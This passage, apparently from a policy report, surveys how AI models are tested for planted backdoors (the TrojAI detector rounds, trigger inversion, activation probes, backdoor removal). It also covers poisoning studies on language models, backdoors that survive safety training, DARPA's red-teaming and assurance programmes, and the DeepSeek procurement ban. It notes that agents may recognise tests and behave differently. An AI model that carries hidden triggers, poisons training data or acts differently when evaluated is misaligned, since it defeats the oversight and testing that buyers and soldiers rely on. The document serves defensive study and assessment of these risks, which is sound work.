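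Σ L(f(x′ᵢ), lorry) + λ|m|

where L is the error measured against the answer "lorry", |m| is the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size counts. It repeats the search for every other class. A clean model will usually need a large patch before it calls everything a lorry. If a small patch is enough for one class and no other, the buyer has good reason to suspect a backdoor.

The buyer can also check the result by pasting the patch on to new pictures. NIST's partners at Johns Hopkins University tried this kind of search on backdoored road-sign classifiers. They looked at the patches that fooled a model more than 80% of the time. Where the planted trigger affected the same type of sign as the patch, 73% of these patches produced the trigger's intended label, and most of them resembled the trigger.

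Searching for a backdoor takes a lot of computing, especially when a model has many classes. A team at Purdue University cut the time by 62–99% compared with earlier methods by focusing on whichever class the search was progressing on most. Object detectors take even longer to search because they consider many possible boxes in each picture. Older scanners averaged 50 hours per model, when NIST allowed ten minutes. The Purdue team's replacement, ODSCAN, drops unpromising boxes early and finishes in a few minutes.

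Text poses a different problem because a program cannot change a word in small steps, as it can a pixel's brightness. The Purdue team's PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts those. It then checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to the most likely words. On 3,839 language classifiers, it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9.

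Language models that write whole sentences needed another approach. BAIT, also from Purdue, searches for the hidden response instead of the trigger. Once a model trained to produce a fixed sentence has the first word, it assigns each next word a probability close to 1. BAIT therefore tries every word in the vocabulary as the first word, and flags the model if it continues with the same sentence after many unrelated prompts.

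### Scores by round

The table gives some of the best ROC-AUC scores that Reese and colleagues list for each method. A dash means that they list none.

| Round | Task of the models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | – | 0.91 |
| March 2021 | Judging the tone of a text | – | 0.95 |
| January 2022 | Three language tasks | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | Detecting objects | 0.96 | 0.96 |
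| September 2022 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| February 2023 | Detecting objects | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent in a game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Recognising Android malware | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Writing text (language models) | – | 1.00 |

The heading "trigger inversion" fits some of the methods only loosely. For the game, SRI's detector measured how sensitive the agent's decisions were to each part of its input, and did not reconstruct a trigger.

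The two object-detection rounds matter most for the drone. In August 2022 NIST used two network designs and one dataset, and a simple classifier working on the weights scored 0.96. In February 2023 it used several datasets and more designs, and the same method scored 0.52, no better than guessing. The best weight analysis in that round scored 0.75, while trigger inversion fell only from 0.96 to 0.93. A buyer who takes models from different suppliers will see variety more like that of February 2023, so the August 2022 score is a poor guide to how well weight analysis would work in practice. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful method overall, particularly for the larger models.

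The perfect score for language models is less impressive than it looks because the test set contained only twelve models, all with the same general kind of backdoor, in which a fixed phrase triggered a fixed response.

### Detectors that learned the test

NIST also ran detectors on models from rounds they had not been built for, using three image-classification rounds from August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. A detector from Arm and the University of California San Diego did well on the December models but poorly on the other two rounds, although the task was the same.

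Some detectors had memorised the published models. In the February 2021 round, a team from Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors in a row that scored very well on the published models and badly on the withheld ones. Its next detector did worse on the published models but better on the withheld ones, and passed the target. The team had also made progress over time, and by that round it had detectors that also worked well on the August models and tolerably on the December ones.

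In much of this testing, detectors still worked fairly well when the network design or dataset changed, but they were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the type of trigger. Nobody can test every combination of such settings. For the February 2021 round, NIST counted about 900 million possible combinations and had roughly 300 models to analyse.

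Moving detectors between kinds of task was even harder. The general idea of a method carried over from images to text, but the teams had to rebuild much of the detector each time. One encouraging exception, within a single field, was SRI's detector for game-playing agents, which scored 0.99 in the environment it was built for and 0.98 in a new one without adjustment.

In most rounds the planted triggers worked nearly every time. An attacker can sometimes succeed with a less reliable trigger, for instance if thousands of people use the model and give it many chances to work. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute therefore tested the detectors on models that NIST had rejected because their backdoors were too unreliable. For question-answering models, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05. The result was much worse for language models. Four detectors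 with perfect scores in the official round were run on twelve models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, and the weakest of the four did about as well as guessing. The rejected models may be unusual in other ways too, so these results call for some caution. The Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which has released leftover models from other TrojAI rounds, warns users that they may be poorly trained.

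Combining detectors from several teams gave better results on the test models than combining detectors from one team, presumably because different teams' detectors made different mistakes. The gain was less consistent on the holdout models, a second withheld set that NIST used to check for memorisation.

### Probes inside language models

The Software Engineering Institute also examined whether a backdoor is visible inside a language model while it is active. As a model reads a text, every layer produces a long list of numbers h. The researchers collected these lists for texts that activated the backdoor and for texts that did not, and calculated the average of each group, μ₁ and μ₀. The difference between the averages gives a direction, and the score of any new text is how far it lies along that direction:

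score = (μ₁ − μ₀) · h

They did this for every layer of 40 models from NIST's April 2024 set. The best layer for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. The signal was generally present after the fourth of 32 layers. To check that the probe was not just recognising a word, they repeated the experiment with ordinary texts that contained the last word of the trigger, and the best scores stayed about the same.

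The best probes averaged 0.998 when the hidden response always came straight after the trigger in the training examples, but only 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. An attacker has no reason to keep the response in a fixed position, since that makes the backdoor easier to detect.

These scores can't be compared with those in the table, because the probes classified texts and the detectors classified models. To train a probe, the researchers needed labelled examples of texts with the trigger, and a buyer who has those has already found the backdoor. A probe might still be useful afterwards, to block inputs that activate a backdoor nobody has managed to remove. The same group also tried a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels and breaks a model's internal numbers down into simpler features. They found features for subjects such as music and quantity, but none for the backdoor.

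### "Natural" trojans

A model that has learned a shortcut, such as recognising military lorries by the muddy tracks under them, can behave as if it had a backdoor although nobody planted one. Reese and colleagues call such flaws natural trojans. In their example, a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of site has learned that sports fields mean schools. An opponent who worked this out could build a football pitch at a military base so that the model would classify the base as a school.

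Johns Hopkins researchers suggested searching for these shortcuts by taking all pictures of one type of site, dividing them by a circumstance that shouldn't matter, and testing whether the model's error rate differs between the groups by more than chance allows. Using satellite images from over 200 countries, they found that a model's error rate on military facilities differed sharply between photographs taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times. A buyer can run this test on a drone's model without any theory of backdoors, as long as the test pictures are labelled with details such as time, place and cloud cover.

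Natural shortcuts are a likely source of false alarms. In most of the rounds the researchers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean models drew false alarms from at least half of the teams. These models tended to have had more training against specially designed inputs, so a defence against one attack may make a clean model look as if it has a backdoor. In one language round, half of these models were trained on the same collection of grocery reviews.

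It is less certain whether these clean models contained usable shortcuts. The researchers searched road-sign classifiers for small patches that acted like triggers and found some that worked fairly often. But after they excluded patches that overlapped with planted triggers, none worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. They concluded that natural flaws had probably not distorted the programme's scores. The difference between a natural flaw and a planted trigger may not matter much to a buyer, because a patch that hides a vehicle from a surveillance drone half the time is a serious fault in either case.

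### Removing a backdoor

A buyer who finds a backdoor may not want to throw away an expensive model. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to include removal, and NIST scored the attempts with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (reduction in the trigger's success rate ÷ original success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If the trigger's success rate falls from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

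One approach, selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean examples with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with a few correct examples. Another approach resets the last layer and retrains the rest. Both did well on some image models, but language models were much harder to clean. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time. An example program that NIST supplied to the teams scored 0.45. These figures overstate how well the methods worked, because clean models in the test automatically got full marks for the first half of the fidelity formula.

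Backdoor removal is unsolved mainly because nobody can confirm that it has worked. A tester who knows the trigger can try it again, but a buyer usually doesn't know it, and a model may have several. Cleaning also reduces accuracy somewhat, even in a model that had no backdoor. Ordinary safety training is no substitute for cleaning. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which backdoors in language models survived such training. In some cases, training against bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

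Anti-BAD, a competition that ran into 2026, showed signs of progress. Entrants had to clean backdoored models for six tasks. A simple method, averaging the weights of several backdoored models, scored 81.15 points. The winner scored higher than models trained without any backdoor, which averaged 87.45. That is a much better result than TrojAI's for language models, but the competition supplied several models for each task, and the drone's buyer has only one.

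### Why language models are a "security crisis"

Reese and colleagues use this phrase for large language models, which they say make traditional detection methods obsolete. The perfect scores of April 2024 were for backdoors triggered by fixed phrases. A trigger can also be a subject, such as computer science, or something about the course of a conversation, so there may be no particular phrase to search for, and there are far too many possible texts to try them all. TrojAI's largest models, with 9 billion weights, were also small compared with those that companies now sell, and its teams did not test agents, in which a backdoor can trigger actions as well as text.

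An attacker also needs little data to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models write gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

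If an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size, larger models are easier to poison, because a bigger collection offers more places to slip in 250 documents. Many people had assumed the opposite, because they thought an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data. The finding weakens NIST's point that attackers will struggle to gain control over training, at least for models that learn from the open web. However, the study tested a harmless and very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether the result holds for larger models or more complicated behaviour.

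Detection has improved a little since the TrojAI teams finished. In February 2026 Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner for language models. Such models tend to memorise the examples that created a backdoor, so the scanner prompts a model to repeat fragments of its training text, then looks among them for phrases that change its internal activity and its answers in a characteristic way. SRI, which also got a perfect score in the April 2024 round, had already used memorisation in TrojAI. The Microsoft scanner is more practical because it needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the response and only has to run the model, without the heavy computation of trigger inversion. But it still needs the model's files, works best when the hidden response is a fixed text, and can't find the subtler triggers that worry Reese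 and colleagues.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can give some kinds of model a backdoor that no efficient method can detect.

### What an alarm is worth

About half of NIST's models had a backdoor. The share among models that a government might consider is unknown but surely much smaller, so an alarm about one of those models is more likely to be false.

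Suppose an agency scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have a backdoor. Its detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which would be a respectable performance by TrojAI's standards. It flags 9 of the 10 backdoored models and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. If half of the models had a backdoor, as in NIST's tests, the same detector would flag 4,500 backdoored models and 250 clean ones, and about 95% of its alarms would be real.

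A second detector helps if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Run on the 509 suspects with the same error rates, it would leave about 8 backdoored models and 25 clean ones, so roughly a quarter of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice the gain would be smaller because detectors often make the same mistakes, as shown by the clean models that at least half of the TrojAI teams misclassified. Trigger inversion has an advantage here because it produces a suspected trigger that an analyst can test.

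In the example, passing the scan lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500. This improvement depends on the 90% detection rate, which the agency can measure only on backdoors it knows how to make. The rate might be close to zero for a new kind of trigger, and passing the scan would then be almost no evidence that the model is clean.

Reese and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the programme. They want organisations to set up a red team (a group authorised to attack the organisation's own systems) or a certification body. DARPA's assurance programmes have taken this idea further. Reese and colleagues also recommend choosing data carefully, checking provenance, filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use, since no single safeguard is enough.

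For the drone, the army has only a few models to scan, so it could spend weeks on a single alarm. It could test the suspected patch by pasting it on to new pictures and by laying a printed copy on a lorry. It could also have the aerial-imagery firm repeat the tests on the uncompressed model. If the patch worked there too, the fault would have come from the firm or from further upstream, and the army would know which supplier to question first.

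## DARPA's assurance programmes: testing by attack, proof by construction and traceable components

NIST tested the TrojAI detectors on standalone models, but soldiers use a model as part of a vehicle or a drone, often in bad weather and against an opponent trying to interfere with it. DARPA has funded research on this larger problem since 2017.

### Assured Autonomy and GARD

DARPA started Assured Autonomy in 2017 to find ways to show that machines with learned components are safe. Such a machine can change after approval because developers retrain it or it meets conditions they did not foresee. The researchers therefore tried to keep the safety argument up to date during use, partly by monitoring for unfamiliar inputs.

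One test case was an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway's centre line. Researchers connected it to a flight simulator and used software to search for conditions in which the aircraft strayed. Retraining the network on what they found removed several of the failures. The programme produced tools for this kind of search and for the mathematical analysis of neural networks. But a search in a simulator can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce, and the programme dealt mainly with accidents rather than deliberate attacks.

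GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) sought defences against opponents who try to deceive AI systems. In announcing it, DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car's software misread as a 45 mph sign. Unlike the sticker in Gu and colleagues' experiment, such an alteration works without poisoned training data. DARPA wanted more general defences than earlier ones, which protected against specific attacks their designers had chosen in advance.

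Researchers in the GARD programme built a testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) described as a way to test a defence against known attacks and then vary the scenario to see whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, called techniques for defending finished models "brand new" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*.

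The Pentagon planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had produced state-of-the-art defences and that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office had received some of the tools. A developer can use these tools to compare two defences under the same attacks, but they cannot be used to estimate how often an attack would succeed against a vehicle in the field.

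### Attacks outside the laboratory

DARPA opened the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to bidders in March 2025. The programme summary, *SABER*, says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Researchers had demonstrated many attacks, but mostly in laboratories or simulations.

DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) explains why published attack results may not carry over to the field. In most experiments, the attacker already has the model's weights and controls every image exactly. A real opponent has to obtain the weights or attack without them, and also cope with glare, rain and a moving camera. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound and considers it an open question how close a field attack would come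 to them.

The danger could also be greater than the laboratory work suggests. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, complained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An opponent might instead interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the data for the next round of training. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said that nobody had fully explored how an opponent could combine these attacks.

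In the Pentagon's established tests for ordinary cybersecurity, testers first look for weaknesses with the system's developers and later attack the system as an opponent would. According to Bastian's (2025) presentation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, the Pentagon had no working equivalent for AI. It had no adequate tools, no procedures, no test ground and no guidelines for certifying assessors.

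### A ground vehicle and a drone

SABER's red team consists of a government group, which plans and runs the assessments, and companies that supply the tools. The developers of a ground vehicle and a drone lend their machines.

The vehicle drives itself across rough country to a destination, probably using cameras, thermal sensors, laser ranging, radar and satellite positioning. The red team tries to lower its average speed. The drone has rotors and will probably carry only optical and thermal sensors. Its AI is meant to let it finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming has cut off its operator, and the red team tries to make more of these missions fail. Bastian chose machines that differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement, hoping that methods that work on both will also work on other systems.

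Both machines depend on models that interpret sensor data, like the vehicle detector on the hypothetical surveillance drone. DARPA has excluded generative models from SABER, so the programme will produce little evidence about language models.

Each machine's assessment lasts nine months and includes four field experiments of at least a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. The companies then develop better tools, and the team tries again under conditions as close to real use as DARPA can make them. The setting includes a working system for retraining the model. DARPA told bidders that it would test this system with poisoned data, but did not guarantee that the developers would train on whatever the red team planted, which a real attacker could not count on either.

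SABER's red team may use an ordinary computer intrusion to reach the model or its data, but it may not take over the machine's steering, because that would not test the model. If a person supervises the machine, their decisions also count towards the result. DARPA will pass the findings on to the developers, but SABER does not pay for defences.

### How much the red team knows

According to the solicitation, the team will start without passwords, model weights or ready-made backdoors. In the later *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA added that it would experiment with four levels of access. It did not define them, but testers generally use the terms as follows:

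- **White-box:** the team has the weights and knows the design.
- **Grey-box:** it has some of this information, such as the type of network.
- **Black-box:** it can give the system inputs and observe the outputs.
- **Hidden-box:** it can't even do that, and has to prepare with whatever it can learn from outside.

Comparing results across access levels may be more useful to an army than any single result. Guarding the weights protects against an attack that works only with white-box access, but secrecy achieves little if the attack works about as well with hidden-box access. The army in the invented example should be careful with a reassuring hidden-box result, because its drone's base model is public. An opponent could download that model and practise on something close to the version the drone uses.

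### Scoring the red team

DARPA measures progress with a figure called AI Red Team Effectiveness, or ARTE:

ARTE = 1 ÷ (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the machine's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights θ add up to 1 and reflect how much each of the three matters in the operation. A damaging, quick and cheap attack makes the sum small and ARTE large. DARPA wants ARTE to rise above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine.

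Suppose the vehicle normally averages 6 metres per second and the red team slows it to 3, so P is 0.5. With T = 0.4, C = 0.6 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the sum is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.5, and ARTE is 2. Five months later the team slows the vehicle by the same amount, but with T = 0.1 and C = 0.3. The sum falls to 0.35 and ARTE rises to 2.86, which beats the 40% target even though the vehicle is no slower than before.

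That is a sensible way to judge a red team, since an attack that any opponent can mount is worse than one that takes a year to prepare. But an official deciding about the vehicle needs the three parts separately. Bastian offers 1/ARTE as a proxy for operational security risk, but it is easy to misread because it falls as the attacks get better. The targets also measure improvement on the team's own first attempt, so a team that starts badly will find them easier to meet.

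### Contracts and results so far

Three contracts are public. BAE Systems has one worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin has one worth $4.7 million, according to the procurement database BidPulsar. Kitware, a software company, shares a $4 million contract with Scientific Systems Company, an autonomy specialist (Kitware, 2026). Kitware leads the work on physical attacks and will take part in field tests.

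DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in November 2025. HigherGov (2026), another database, lists BAE's contract as running from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. The plan allows four months for preparation. If DARPA has kept to it since February, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and will finish in February 2027, and the drone exercise will run from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the four vehicle experiments should have taken place by the end of November 2026.

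DARPA had published no results by early December 2026. It may never publish many, because participants in the exercises need a Secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. Secrecy is reasonable for a list of weaknesses in a military vehicle, but outsiders cannot check the findings, and a foreign buyer of a similar vehicle may not learn of them.

Soldiers have probably already used SABER's ground system. One bidder's question assumed that the vehicle would come from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on off-road driving, and DARPA's answer did not correct this. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes an engineer brigade using RACER software in a mine-clearing demonstration in October 2025. A month later, a cavalry regiment sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance in a mock battle. Both events were exercises, so little was at stake, but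 they took place before the first SABER contract and show how far soldiers can go in adopting a system before anyone has assessed it under attack.

### CLARA: conclusions with proofs

Even the best red team can try only some of the possible attacks. DARPA's CLARA programme (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) instead pairs a system's conclusions with proofs that a computer can check.

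The proofs come from automated reasoning, in which software derives conclusions from written facts and rules. Its strength is that a person can follow every step. Benjamin Grosof, who manages CLARA, previously worked on a pilot that checked banking transactions against Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve rule. In his slides, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026), Grosof reports that the pilot was about 1,000 times faster than the existing, essentially manual method and produced about a hundredth as many false alarms. Banks already have exact records of their transactions, but nobody can write exact rules for recognising a lorry in a photograph, so that task needs machine learning.

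Companies already combine reasoning programs with language models, usually by connecting the program to a finished model. DARPA's *CLARA* (2026) describes this as a weak form of assurance. It requires the reasoning to be part of how the model draws its conclusions and, in the programme's second phase, part of how it learns.

Grosof's example of such a combination is DeepProbLog, a research system in which a neural network reads handwritten digits and a written rule adds them up. Suppose that the network gives the first picture a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8. It gives the second picture 0.9 for a 5 and 0.1 for a 6. Only 3 + 5 makes 8, so

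P(sum = 8) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

The same rule gives 0.08 for a sum of 9, 0.18 for 13 and 0.02 for 14. The system can also show why it answered 8: the first picture is probably a 3, the second is probably a 5, and 3 + 5 = 8. Software can check the addition without trusting the network.

The rule also helps with training. If the correct sum is 8, the error is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. Training passes this error back through the rule and adjusts the network's weights to make "3" and "5" more likely. Over many examples, the network learns to read digits even though nobody has labelled any of them. DARPA hopes that methods like this will need less training data, which would help with subjects such as rare armoured vehicles.

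### A valid proof from a wrong label

In a military example, Grosof wants a built-in rule against targeting anything too close to a school bus. Suppose the rule allows a system to propose a target only if it is a military vehicle and no school bus is within 200 metres. The network labels the objects and the reasoning software applies the rule. If the network recognises a bus 150 metres from the target, the system rejects the target and reports the reason. An officer can read and correct the rule without any retraining.

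Now suppose the bus is covered in dust and the network labels it a lorry. The software finds no school bus within 200 metres and proves that the rule permits the target. A checker will accept the proof because every step is valid given the labels, and it does not test whether the labels are correct. A backdoor that changed the label would have the same effect. The proof is still useful to investigators afterwards, because they can see at once that the rule was sound and the label was wrong.

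Probabilities lessen the problem but do not remove it. In DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a prospective bidder objected that reasoning with probabilities gives guarantees only if the learned probabilities are well calibrated. A network is well calibrated if, for example, about 2% of the objects to which it gives a 2% chance of being a bus are buses. If the rule tolerates a risk of 1% and the network gives the dusty bus a 0.5% chance of being a bus, the system will prove that the target is acceptable. But if one in ten such dusty shapes is a bus, the true risk is 10%, twenty times the figure in the proof.

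DARPA answered that CLARA's systems should also indicate how good their probabilities are, for example by giving upper and lower bounds. With bounds of 0.1% and 15%, a cautious rule would reject the target. This is an improvement, but somebody has to estimate the bounds from data, and they may be wrong for places where there is none. The bidder had also asked what level of probability should permit an attack with a school bus nearby. DARPA gave no figure, and no proof could supply one, because choosing that level is a legal and moral judgement.

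The calculations can also become too long to carry out. Fully describing how 600 true-or-false statements depend on each other takes about 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten that do not affect each other, 61,440 numbers (60 × 2¹⁰) are enough. CLARA's teams have to find this sort of structure, and DARPA counts learning it from data among the programme's technical challenges. The shortcut works only if the groups are independent. On a street full of smoke, the network may mislabel everything at once, and a calculation that treats its errors as unrelated will underestimate the risk.

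DARPA limits each team to $2 million for the whole programme, including any prizes from two contests in which teams combine their software. After extending the deadline for proposals, DARPA (2026) moved the planned start to 22 June 2026. In the first phase, which lasts 15 months, a team has to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of reasoning, provide proofs for the results, and make no more errors than the best existing system. In the second phase, which lasts nine months, the team has to add another kind of machine learning, and the limit on computing time covers training as well as answering.

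On this schedule the first phase ends in about September 2027, so it can't be judged yet. DARPA classes the work as basic research, and an army that buys a finished vehicle detector will not benefit until someone builds products this way. DARPA also accepts proposals that combine existing models, which could be a quicker route.

### AI Forge: tracing what changed

DARPA's *AI Forge*, a research agenda from June 2026, covers the language models and agents that SABER leaves out. DARPA wrote it with the National Science Foundation and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They chose its research problems at a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The programme will give university teams access to the largest models and the computers to run them. The agenda describes research the agencies want done and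 does not report results.

One problem is provenance. AI agents now write code, generate training data and fine-tune other models, so an error made by an agent rather than a person can spread through the supply chain. DARPA wants a record of the whole chain that would let an official see what is running, which parts an AI wrote, what has changed since the last version and how the change affects the risk.

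Signatures and registers, which DARPA includes among the possible methods, help with the first of these. For changes in behaviour it proposes "diff testing", in which engineers run two versions of a model on the same inputs and study where they disagree. Suppose that the army tests two versions of its drone's detector on 10,000 pictures. Both are right on 9,200. The old version alone is right on another 200 and the new one alone on another 300, so accuracy rises from 94% to 95% even though the new version makes 200 mistakes that the old one did not. If most of those mistakes involve vehicles in snow, the army should keep the old version for its northern units.

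Diff testing, like any test on ordinary inputs, can miss a backdoor. DARPA also thinks that guaranteeing data integrity is probably impossible for models that learn from the open internet, and has put resistance to poisoned data on the agenda as a separate problem.

### Tests that predict, and failures with a long history

DARPA also wants evaluations that predict how an AI agent will perform on a real mission. Existing benchmarks predict this poorly, partly because they are simpler than real operations and partly because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave differently. The agenda calls for tests in which evaluators interfere during the mission, for example by cutting a data link halfway through, and for scenarios that keep changing so that agents cannot learn them in advance. The results would be used as evidence in an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system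 is acceptable for a stated use.

The hardest part is estimating the risk of rare disasters. If an agent completes n independent test missions without a disaster, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/n. To show that it is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean missions, and the real missions have to resemble the tests. Nobody can run that many in the field. Simulation makes that many runs feasible, but, as in Assured Autonomy, the results may not hold for conditions the simulator leaves out. Deliberate attempts to cause a failure can find disasters much sooner, but they don't show how often those disasters would happen by chance.

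Officials can test an evaluation method by comparing its predictions with results in the field. If it predicts success in 90% of missions and units then record 70% over several hundred missions, officials should stop relying on it. The armed forces have to keep comparable records after delivery to make this check possible.

Another problem on the agenda is failures that develop over many steps. Suppose an army uses a hosted language model as an agent to plan supply convoys. At step 12, the agent reads an outdated message that a bridge is closed and copies it into its notes. At step 60, it sends the lorries on a long detour, and they run out of fuel. The detour looks foolish, but its cause is the note made 48 steps earlier. The army has no access to the weights, so it cannot look for the cause inside the model.

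With a complete record of the agent's inputs, notes and actions, investigators could replay the mission from step 12 with and without the message. They would have to repeat each version because a language model's output varies from run to run. If the agent chose the detour in 17 of 20 replays with the message and in 2 of 20 without it, they would have good evidence that the message caused the detour. They could then ask who had left the message in the database and why the agent had no check on the age of its information. DARPA wants methods that produce such testable explanations from outside the model, along with records that nobody can alter without being detected.

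The replay is valid only if it uses the same model that was running at the time of the accident. If the supplier has since replaced the hosted model, investigators cannot run a valid replay unless the contract obliges the supplier to keep old versions.

### What an official could use

| Programme | Evidence it could provide | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Failures that software finds in simulation | Failures that the simulator cannot reproduce |
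| GARD | Scores for defences against known attacks | The effect of new attacks, or of any attack in the field |
| SABER | The damage that skilled attackers do to the complete machine | What better attackers could do |
| CLARA | Proof that a decision follows from rules and labels | Whether the labels are right |
| AI Forge | Records of changes, predictions of field performance, causes of past failures | Whether researchers can deliver any of these |

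An official deciding on the surveillance drone would probably learn most from a test like SABER's. One cheap and repeatable attack that makes the drone miss vehicles is enough reason to delay it or restrict its use. A failed attack proves much less, only that a particular team did not succeed with the access and time it had. The official could still write such a test into a contract, by requiring that the detection rate fall by no more than a fifth when a red team with black-box access and four weeks to prepare attacks the drone.

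If the army connects the drone to a weapon, proofs become more valuable, because the rules on when to fire must hold in every case and no one can test them all. A red team could then concentrate on the labels. Neither proofs nor red-teaming would show who made the base model or who can change it.

The evidence from SABER will also become outdated quickly. DARPA says RACER's developers can retrain its software for new terrain in a day, while one SABER exercise takes nine months. A proof that the rules are consistent still holds after retraining if the rules haven't changed, but the network's perception has to be measured again. Diff testing could help. If two versions behave almost identically in the situations the red team exploited, an official has some reason to apply the old findings to the new version. If they don't, the red team has to test the new version.

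### From research to operational testing

GARD's tools reached the Chief Digital and AI Office, but there is no public sign that any Pentagon purchase has depended on a result from these programmes. Before work on SABER began, DARPA named the organisations that should take over its methods. They include US Cyber Command, an Army office that provides simulated threats, and the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether new weapons work under realistic conditions.

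In a memo of May 2025, two months after DARPA had invited proposals for SABER, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that last office cut to 46 staff, about half the previous number. He cited an internal review that had found redundant functions and functions that no law required. The office must still by law oversee the testing of major weapons, and the armed services run most of the tests themselves. But red-teaming of AI is new, needs specialists and has few established rules, so a smaller office will find it harder to adopt. Even if SABER produces a good method in 2028, the office may have too few people to insist on its use.

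The US Army has separately awarded a $6.3 million contract for GUARD, software intended to detect unpredictable behaviour in autonomous systems and their underlying models, according to CDO Magazine's *US Army Awards Contract to Develop AI Risk-Detection Software for Autonomous Systems* (2026).

In March 2026 the Army's Armaments Center, which develops guns and ammunition, asked companies for research on AI assurance. *Army eyes artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning assurance* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that the Center wants methods to detect poisoned data and to certify that a dataset is complete. It also wants a new standard for accepting AI systems when nobody can trace requirements to source code and from there to function, which suggests that the existing programmes have not produced one. Companies have until March 2031 to submit ideas.

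## DeepSeek: excluding models by country of origin

A buyer that cannot test every model for hidden flaws can refuse to deal with suppliers it distrusts. The US Congress did this with DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose parent is the investment firm High Flyer. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight language model that wrote code about as well as the leading models of the time. By the end of that year Congress had banned DeepSeek's AI from the Pentagon's computers and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

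### What section 1532 covers

The ban is section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the section's text in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The ban covers any AI, "or successor artificial intelligence", that DeepSeek or High Flyer developed. It also covers AI from any organisation that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%.

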